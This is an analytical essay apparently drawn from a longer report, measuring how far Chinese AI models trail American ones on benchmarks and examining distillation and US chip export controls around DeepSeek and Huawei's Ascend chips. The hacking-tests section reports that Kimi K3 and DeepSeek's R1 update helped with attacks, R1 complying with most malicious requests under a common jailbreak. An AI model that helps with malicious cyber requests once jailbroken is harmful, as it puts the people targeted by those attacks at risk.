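The simplest way to measure the lag is to count the months between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. *How far behind are open models* (2026), from the researchers who run WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, gives an example. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and R1 crossed several of the same score thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months.

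Amodei gave a longer lag for V3, which he judged close in performance to American models seven to ten months older. He seems to have counted from training dates, since that range matches the time between Anthropic's training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's training of V3, while the release dates are only about six months apart. R1's lag was probably shorter because its reinforcement learning still took little compute.

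Both figures measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, contrasts this with a forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. That lag is a forecast that depends on guesses about future compute and talent. If progress at the frontier speeds up, a follower that is six months behind by the first measure could need much longer than six months to reach today's best model.

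The WeirdML researchers applied the backward-looking method to 17 benchmarks. They set thresholds on each one, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. This gave about 110 lags. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the organisers do not publish.

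The difference probably arises because developers tune their models to public tests or fail to filter the questions out of their training text. Other errors could make the gap look larger than it is. To keep test questions private, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private benchmark, which may have raised the scores of closed models. The researchers suspect that the gap is larger on real work than on any benchmark, because rich companies have more customers to learn from, but they call this speculation.

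### A single index

Few benchmarks test every important model, so Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the Chinese lag on a given day as the time since an American model first scored more than one point above that day's best Chinese score. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

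Even on a single index, the size of the lag depends on how it is measured. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and no American model did much better until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. K2.6 was therefore eight months behind the last leading American model it beat and five months behind the first one that beat it. Both are fair measures of the lag. The confidence interval for K2.6 is also wide, from 148.4 to 159.3, and its upper end is above the estimate for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

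Epoch AI's best-known figures are for the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, which averaged three months in data to October 2025 and four months in the period since January 2026. These lags are shorter than the seven-month Chinese lag partly because Epoch AI uses a lenient test of whether a model has caught up. It refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and treats an open model as level with an earlier leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, so a model that is probably worse can still count as equal. If Epoch AI compared its best estimates of the scores instead, the four-month lag would be six months.

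The same leniency explains why the reported lag in months is short relative to the gap in points. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at eight points and compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, twice the reported lag.

Comparing open models with closed ones has recently given similar results to comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. The results differ more for the period before mid-2024, when Meta made the best open models. In the WeirdML analysis, counting only Chinese open models made the lag for those earlier years notably larger. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored almost exactly the same as the best Chinese open model, so leaving out closed Chinese models made no difference. That could change if more Chinese developers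 stop publishing their weights.

All these estimates are based on public release dates, so they don't account for models that companies keep internal. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their most capable models internally for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Its writer personally estimates that this adds two months to the American lead.

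### Two months or eight for V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), the model's technical report puts it three to six months behind the frontier, though ChinaTalk's writers thought the gap felt larger. DeepSeek has less reason to exaggerate when it admits to trailing than when it chooses which benchmarks to report.

The reported lag of eight months comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, the larger version, on nine benchmarks in five fields. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen and reported, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent:

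| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Expert science problems (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

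V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the last three tests, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so no developer could have trained on it.

To turn such scores into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty. The higher a model's ability relative to a task's difficulty, the more likely the model is to solve it, with a chance of one half when the two are equal. CAISI scaled the abilities so that every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four, and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten. CAISI fitted trend lines through the best American and Chinese models, using 35 models and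 16 benchmarks, and found the American line about eight months ahead.

There is good reason to trust CAISI's scores, because it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its conversion of those scores into a lag in months is less certain because it gave each of the five fields equal weight. Abstract reasoning, where V4 did badly, has one benchmark but counts as much as mathematics, which has three and where V4 did well. Weighting the fields by how people use the models might produce a different lag.

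CAISI also belongs to a government that wants to be ahead. The announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI compared R1, an update of R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than V3.1 in software engineering and hacking, but CAISI did not express the gap in months. It also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than an American model of similar ability. By V4 this had largely reversed, and DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

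### Hacking tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reported that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

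The gap may not have narrowed on the hardest tasks. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's later Kimi K3 on 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, measuring how far each model got towards a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the best American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. CAISI had found a similar weakness in DeepSeek's models the year before, when R1's update complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. A follower's safeguards can therefore lag much further behind than its capabilities, which may trail by only a few months.

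### Whether the lag has changed

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | V3 with older American models | 7–10 |
| *How far behind are open models* | January 2025 | R1 with o1-preview | 4.3 |
| Epoch AI | to October 2025 | Open with closed models, one index, near-ties count as equal | 3 |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese with American models, one index | 7 on average (4–14) |
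| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4 with the frontier, its own judgement | 3–6 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro with American models, five fields | 8 |
| Epoch AI | since January 2026 | Open with closed models, one index, near-ties count as equal | 4 (6 on a stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Open with closed models, 17 benchmarks | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
| AISI | July 2026 | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models, hacking only | 4–7 |

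The table doesn't show a trend, because the methods differ from row to row. Only repeated measurements by the same group using the same method can show whether the lag has changed, and there are three sets of these. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag rose from three months to four, which is within the noise. On WeirdML, the lag was smallest around R1 and has grown since. AISI found that the lag shrank, but only for hacking.

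The lag has therefore stayed roughly the same since R1, though in general ability it may have grown slightly from an unusually low starting point. Rhodium Group had reported that American officials expected the chip controls to matter more as Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread outside China. If the controls have mattered more, they have so far added a few months to the lag at most.

Some reports of a closing gap measure the difference in test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at a record low of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) claimed a gap of about 3 per cent. A difference in scores shrinks when both countries' models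 approach full marks, whether or not the follower is catching up. In CAISI's tests, V4 was three points behind GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics and 39 points behind in hacking, so an average over many easy tests would make the two models look nearly equal.

No Chinese model has led the main indexes of general ability, which so far fits the scale claim. In Epoch AI's data, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and in spring 2026 the best Chinese model in its table was still nearly eight points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Chinese models have led narrower rankings. GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps, and scaling01 records Kimi K3 as first on a web-design leaderboard but third on Artificial Analysis's general index. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* leaves open whether a Chinese model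 will take first place on a major leaderboard and keep it.

A steady lag can still matter more as models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up* (2026) that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. R1 and the newer models all trailed the frontier by months, but by 2026 models that far behind had become good enough to earn money.

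### Distillation

A lag of four to eight months is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold each year, the lag formula puts a follower with fixed compute more than 14 months behind. Distillation is the most disputed explanation for the shorter lag. It bears directly on the follower claim, because a company that relies on distillation can get close to the frontier with little compute only while someone with more compute has a better model it can query.

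Within days of R1's release, OpenAI and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that V3 might have learned indirectly from OpenAI-generated answers on web pages in its training text. Outsiders can't settle the matter because DeepSeek has not published that text.

V3's pretraining text ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so any OpenAI answers in it came from models that did not reason at length. Those answers may have made V3 better in general, but they could not have taught it o1's way of working through a problem. DeepSeek must have produced that through reinforcement learning, as it claims, or with later data that it did not disclose.

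There is more evidence for the accusations against other Chinese companies. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models that it attributed to Chinese developers. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, whose exchanges focused on agentic coding. That September it attributed another 151 million to Alibaba. Assuming, for illustration, an average of 1,000 tokens per exchange, the 16 million would total 16 billion tokens. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough to distil it into a smaller model, so the volumes are large enough to matter. But the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and wants stricter export controls, and they do not show how much the models gained from the exchanges.

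Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, the Institute for Progress calculates that the 16-fold American advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. From the little public evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's own experiments with R1, it estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months. The remainder is close to the measured lag. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, adds that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

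Those numbers agree with the lag formula, which gives 13 months for a 16-fold gap if training gets about 13 times cheaper each year, a rate between the benchmark-based estimates of 10 and 20. A fourfold saving from distillation halves the lag at any rate, because four is the square root of 16. The 13-month figure is less certain because it depends on the rate. At Amodei's rate of four, the lag would be two years without distillation and one year with it, and something else would have to explain why Chinese models are closer than that. The faster rates also already include some distillation, so the lag without it may be longer than 13 months.

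That something else could be several things. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. Besides copying methods, they can buy specialised training data months later for a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk guesses that without this slipstream, which includes distillation, Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. Skill is another candidate. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), the open-models newsletter Interconnects says the simplest explanation for Zhipu's closeness to the frontier is that the company is very good at its work, which it has been doing since before ChatGPT existed.

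American companies' efforts to block distillation should help show how much it narrows the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users who harvest outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If distillation closes half the gap and the defences hold, the lag should grow towards a year over the next few generations of models. If the lag stays at about six months, the other explanations will look stronger. Anthropic thinks that blocking distillation and closing the loopholes in export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

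The nine-month figure reported in November 2026 is a forecast of this kind. In the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. He cites no test or study for the number. Sacks had earlier said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", which may be the source, but Ahmed does not say so. The measurement he does cite is Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, about the same as the average for 2023 to 2025.

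## Chips as DeepSeek's constraint, from the H800 to Huawei's Ascend

Chinese developers have trained their best models mostly on American-designed chips, and since October 2022 the US government has limited which of them companies in China may buy. DeepSeek's experience under these rules tests whether a few Western actors hold the compute frontier AI needs (the holder claim) and whether governments can act on that concentration (the control claim).

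### What DeepSeek could lawfully buy

Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips until the autumn of 2022. The AI policy researchers Heim and Huang, writing for ChinaTalk the week after R1's release, credit DeepSeek with Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s.

The October 2022 rule banned sales to China of chips that exceeded two limits, on calculating speed and on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links but not the calculating speed, and sold the result as the H800. A year later the US government dropped the limit on links and judged chips mainly by calculating power, which ended H800 sales. Nvidia replaced it with the H20, which calculates several times more slowly but has fast memory.

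The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 did not change which chips DeepSeek could buy. Its caps on chip exports to other countries might have limited the chips that Chinese companies rent there, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce them.

In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. It relented in July, but Chinese officials then showed little interest in the chip. Analysts at SemiAnalysis suspected this was a tactic to win approval for a stronger chip from the newer Blackwell generation, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

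The H200, which came next, calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 moved applications to sell the H200 in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include proof of sufficient supply in the United States and testing by an American third party. Reuters reported in April that disagreements in both countries over the terms had held up shipments (*DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, The Straits Times).

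| From | Change in US policy | Best Nvidia chip DeepSeek could lawfully buy |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | No general limit on AI chips | A100 |
| October 2022 | Limits on calculating speed and links together | H800 |
| October 2023 | Limits mainly on calculating power | H20 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Nothing comparable |
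| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | H200, with a licence that was hard to use |
| November 2026 | Licence needed to rent out large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | No licensed sales; Nvidia had stopped shipping |

### Why the H800 was enough for V3

Heim and Huang judge that an H800 performs about as well as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. DeepSeek's engineers could program around the H800's slow links between chips, but slow calculation is much harder to work around.

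An export rule restricts future purchases but does not affect chips a company already owns. DeepSeek trained V3 at the end of 2024 on 2,048 H800s, more than a year after selling them to China became illegal, but it could have bought them lawfully in 2023. V3 is therefore good evidence that the October 2022 rule failed, but weak evidence about the 2023 rule. In January 2025, Heim and Huang argued that real restrictions on AI chips began in October 2023 and that it was premature to call them ineffective.

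Such a rule works slowly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a Chinese and an American company each own 10,000 chips when a ban begins. The Chinese company buys no more, and the American one doubles its stock every year. The American company has twice as many chips after one year, four times as many after two and eight times as many after three. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, even the eightfold gap is a lag of only about 11 months.

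Heim and Huang expected the controls to hurt most where companies have to replace old data centres and serve many users. AI companies spend 60 to 80 per cent of their compute on deployment, which includes answering users and generating data to train later models. A developer can gather a few thousand chips for one training run far more easily than it can serve a large market. Heim has argued for compute governance for years, so he has an interest in saying that the controls need more time, but the prediction was specific enough to check.

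### Liang on money and chips

Heim and Huang quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

They also quote Liang's estimate that DeepSeek was at a fourfold handicap in efficiency, separate from any shortage of chips. It needed twice the computing power for the same result, and it used data about half as efficiently, which doubled the requirement again. A company with that handicap and a tenth of its rival's chips has, in effect, a fortieth of its rival's computing power. By the lag formula, the handicap alone adds a year if the cost of training falls fourfold annually, and seven months if it falls tenfold.

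The estimate was probably out of date by the time of V3, since even Amodei put V3 only about a factor of two behind the best American models. Heim and Huang suspect that DeepSeek became efficient partly because it once had plenty of compute for trial and error.

Liang gave a second fourfold figure in July 2026, this one about chips. In a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors, he reportedly said that it took four Huawei cards to replace one from Nvidia, and that Huawei was about two years behind. OhmyNews' *엔비디아와 다른 길을 가겠다는 화웨이의 선언* (2026) criticizes the press for quoting this without what followed. Liang had added that DeepSeek would make up the difference with software, and that the only problem with Chinese chips was production capacity.

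### A failed run and a late model

Working with Chinese chips had already set DeepSeek back. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, in an account translated by ChinaTalk, attributes V4's lateness to changes in decision-making at the company and to moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips. In mid-2025 DeepSeek suffered what 36Kr calls a relatively serious training failure. An insider said that the company had to readapt to new chips at the time and that its staff disagreed about the direction of training. ChinaTalk thinks the chip migration probably caused the failure and delayed the company by months, though the disagreements may also have contributed.

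DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. The larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to DeepSeek's technical report. It is 2.4 times the size of V3 but does only about a third more arithmetic per token. A smaller version, Flash, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token.

A model this large and sparse needs a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic it does. At 4 bits per parameter, V4 Pro's parameters alone would take up 800 gigabytes, the memory of ten H800s. Huawei's newest chips come closest to Nvidia's in memory. DeepSeek also wrote many of V4's kernels, the small programs that run on the chip itself, in TileLang, which compiles for several makes of chip. Kernels written in Nvidia's CUDA run only on Nvidia chips.

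Liang's remark about funding did not stay true for long either. According to 36Kr, DeepSeek opened to outside investors in mid-April 2026 because it needed money to train larger models and to keep its staff, several of whom had left for Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi. It had put off training V4 to generate images because it lacked compute and cash. The Straits Times cites a report that DeepSeek sought a valuation above $20 billion and that Alibaba and Tencent were discussing stakes. Liang had earlier turned down a large company that wanted a 20 per cent stake. He paused a follow-on round in July, reportedly because he was frustrated by a leak.

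Chips still limited what DeepSeek could sell. DeepSeek wrote on its price page that a shortage of high-end compute restricted V4 Pro's capacity, and that it expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later in the year. Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), a report from the financial news agency Cailianshe, records the statement. Heim and Huang had predicted this kind of shortage.

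In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimated how many tokens DeepSeek could process on the Huawei chips it had, which Liang had told investors numbered about 16,000. The chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day if they ran only V4 Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if they ran mostly Flash. DeepSeek's revenue and prices implied demand of 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding its free chat service.

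### Which chips trained V4

Much of the confusion about V4 comes from the word "training", which covers both pretraining and post-training. Pretraining requires thousands of chips to communicate constantly. Post-training consists largely of running the pretrained model to generate answers for reinforcement learning, so it resembles *inference*, which is running a model to answer users.

Reuters reported at V4's launch that Huawei said its chips had been "used in some of the V4's training process". Cunningham notes that Huawei did not say which stage. DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Ascend, and The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei* reports that this referred to inference. Two people in the semiconductor industry told the newspaper's reporters that DeepSeek had still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk reached the same conclusion, though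 in one place it writes only that V4 "probably" relied on Nvidia chips.

In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, a June story in the South China Morning Post, Feng (2026) reported that Huawei and three research institutes in Shenzhen had post-trained V4 Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. DeepSeek had published V4's weights six weeks earlier, so the team was refining a finished model, and the project is not evidence of how DeepSeek made it. Cailianshe also notes that the project involved no pretraining.

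| Source | Pretraining | Post-training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Did not name the chips | Did not name the chips | Optimised for Ascend |
| Huawei | Ascend did "some" training, stage not given | Ascend did "some" training, stage not given | All its Ascend supernodes support V4 |
| ChinaTalk | Nvidia | Nvidia, in a number format that also suits Chinese chips | Can run on Ascend |
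| South China Morning Post | Chinese chips still struggle | An outside team used Ascend after the release | Chinese chips already do this well |

None of these sources reports that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Ascend. Huawei's statement is compatible with the others if its chips generated answers for reinforcement learning, and Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly have done much of that computing. DeepSeek most likely pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Ascend for some later work.

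The source of the Nvidia chips is less clear. DeepSeek has acknowledged using them but has not said whether export bans applied to them. They may have been smuggled, and Heim and Huang cite credible reports of large-scale smuggling. DeepSeek could also have lawfully used its older stock or rented chips abroad.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, the controls covered the sale of chips but not of computing time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, had advised that providing computing capacity was not covered because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies made full use of this. According to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), Moonshot AI did about 70 per cent of the pretraining for its Kimi models on Blackwell systems rented overseas.

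Chinese companies with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may also have bought Blackwell chips there without the required licences. Quartz (2026) attributes this opportunity to the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Framework. BIS responded in May 2026 with guidance that such purchases had needed a licence since 2023.

In mid-November 2026 BIS issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips and formally rescinded the Diffusion Framework. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Data centres already providing that much must obtain a licence within 90 days. The rule also requires licences for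 advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless they are going to American companies that report their purchases.

A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 or H800 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of either chip. If DeepSeek had rented its chips abroad, the 2,048 that trained V3 would have been nearly three times the threshold, while the 512 that trained R1's second stage would have been below it. The rule therefore covers large pretraining runs but not the smaller runs a follower needs to turn an existing base model into a reasoning model.

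The rule's legal footing is uncertain. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had earlier backed a bill in Congress to give it this power, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority. BIS (2026) said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was divided.

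The rule still had quick effects. Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) and considered moving up to half. But Chinese factories can't fill the gap, and Reuters expected Tencent's total 2027 spending to fall below its 2026 level. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

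This is stronger evidence for the control claim than anything in DeepSeek's early history. It came four years after the first controls, though, and the same rule gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

### Pretraining on the Ascend 950DT

Pretraining DeepSeek's next model on Huawei chips would test Chinese hardware on the hardest stage of building a model. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* relays the report and adds that DeepSeek meant to use them mainly for inference and, at first, not for training large models. In October The Information reported that DeepSeek planned to start pretraining on the 950DT as early as the end of the year. In November several people in the supply chain told Cailianshe the same and said the model was V5.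 Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, puts the training in 2027. Apparently, either DeepSeek has expanded its plans or the early reports missed part of them.

The 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic at about a fifth of the speed of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, and has half the memory bandwidth, but its links to other chips are slightly faster. Huawei's approach is to use many more chips and connect them well. Huxiu describes two difficulties with this. The first is traffic between chips. When DeepSeek spread a model's experts over 128 Ascend chips instead of eight, the rate at which each chip collected the experts' results fell from 347 to 278 gigabytes a second.

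The other difficulty is breakdowns. Huawei claims that a cluster of 1,000 chips runs for an average of 300 hours between failures. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 would fail about every 19 hours, and its operators would have to isolate the fault and restart from a saved copy each time. Large Nvidia clusters have the same problem, but their operators have had years to build tools for it.

Meituan, a Chinese company with a large delivery business, claims to have already completed a run of this size. In June 2026 it announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion per token, almost exactly the same as V4 Pro. Cunningham estimates that the run took 33 days and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the compute of V3's pretraining. He finds Meituan's account feasible and consistent, though nobody outside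 the company can verify it.

By his figures, each of Meituan's chips did about a fifth as much work per day as each H800 DeepSeek used for V3. Meituan was probably using older chips than the 950DT. The run suggests that Chinese chips can complete pretraining at V4's scale, but LongCat performs well below the frontier, so it remains unclear whether they can produce a leading model.

Cunningham estimates that pretraining a larger model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. He calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days to do this, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s, Nvidia's strongest Blackwell chips, could in theory finish in five. The final run may be a fifth or less of a development programme's total compute, so DeepSeek would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend chips for much of a year. He puts the GB300's advantage at eight to ten times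 in training and three to five times in inference, so Liang's ratio of four to one holds only for inference.

The gap in inference has since narrowed further. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published two hours of data from its servers, where the Ascend chip earned $17.60 an hour and a Blackwell chip $47.50, a ratio of 2.7. The improvement came largely from software, including spreading the experts across more chips. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* warns that pretraining depends on raw computing power, where the gap remains wide. Deutsche Bank's analysts wrote that large-scale pretraining still needs leading overseas chips.

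Whether the Ascend is a better value than Nvidia's Blackwell depends on the price assumed. One widely shared calculation used $37,500 for a 950DT and $50,000 for a Blackwell chip, which makes the Blackwell about twice as good an investment. But by Huxiu's figures, the Inner Mongolia order cost $2.56 billion for 160,000 chips, or $16,000 each. At that price the Ascend would earn slightly more per dollar than the Blackwell, if both prices cover the same equipment. Deutsche Bank thinks DeepSeek pays less for Huawei's chips than other companies do. All the performance data come from DeepSeek, and nobody has checked them independently.

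### Huawei's output and China's share

Liang called production the only problem with Chinese chips, and the production figures partly support him. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, the inference-focused sister chip to the 950DT, in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That would still fall short of demand. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, makes the 950PR without EUV lithography and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Huxiu cites production estimates of several hundred thousand 950DTs a year, of which DeepSeek's order alone would take about 40 per cent.

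Memory is another limit. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, would produce enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's older 910C chips. Huawei has since designed its own memory for the 950 series, which may explain why its target is so much higher, but the target doesn't show how many chips it has delivered.

Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to IDC figures in UDN's *DeepSeek工程師參與華為晶片設計 訓練環節徹底「去輝達化」* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had put Nvidia's share at zero. He had long argued that export controls were making Nvidia lose the Chinese market, so IDC's figure is probably more reliable. JPMorgan expects Chinese-made chips to meet about 80 per cent of the country's demand for AI infrastructure by 2028,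 up from about 40 per cent in 2025.

Those percentages describe a market much smaller than the American one. The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American companies have 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, which leaves the Chinese companies with about 6 per cent of the two groups' total. The estimate compares companies, not countries, and includes compute the Chinese companies rent abroad, so the new rule could lower their share further.

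Huawei's output looks even smaller when measured in equivalent Nvidia chips. If Cunningham's training ratio for the 950DT also applies to the 950PR, 750,000 of the 950PR chips would match about 75,000 to 94,000 GB300s for training. By January 2025, American companies were already building single data centres for hundreds of thousands of chips.

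## How advocates of a Western lead read the episode

Several advocates of an American lead argued that chips mattered more after DeepSeek came close to the frontier. Amodei made the best-known case for this view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had made its progress while the United States was restricting its supply of chips, which seemed to weaken any plan that relied on the restrictions.

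### Amodei's argument

Amodei held this view before R1. A few weeks earlier, he and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, had written an op-ed that described Huawei's chips as much less capable than Nvidia's. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei asks whether the company's releases undermine the case for export controls and concludes that they make the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

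He begins with his point that companies spend the savings from cheaper training on smarter models. If American and Chinese developers all use DeepSeek's methods, the remaining difference is how many chips each side can use.

Dario Amodei argued that R1 came so close to o1 because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end soon.

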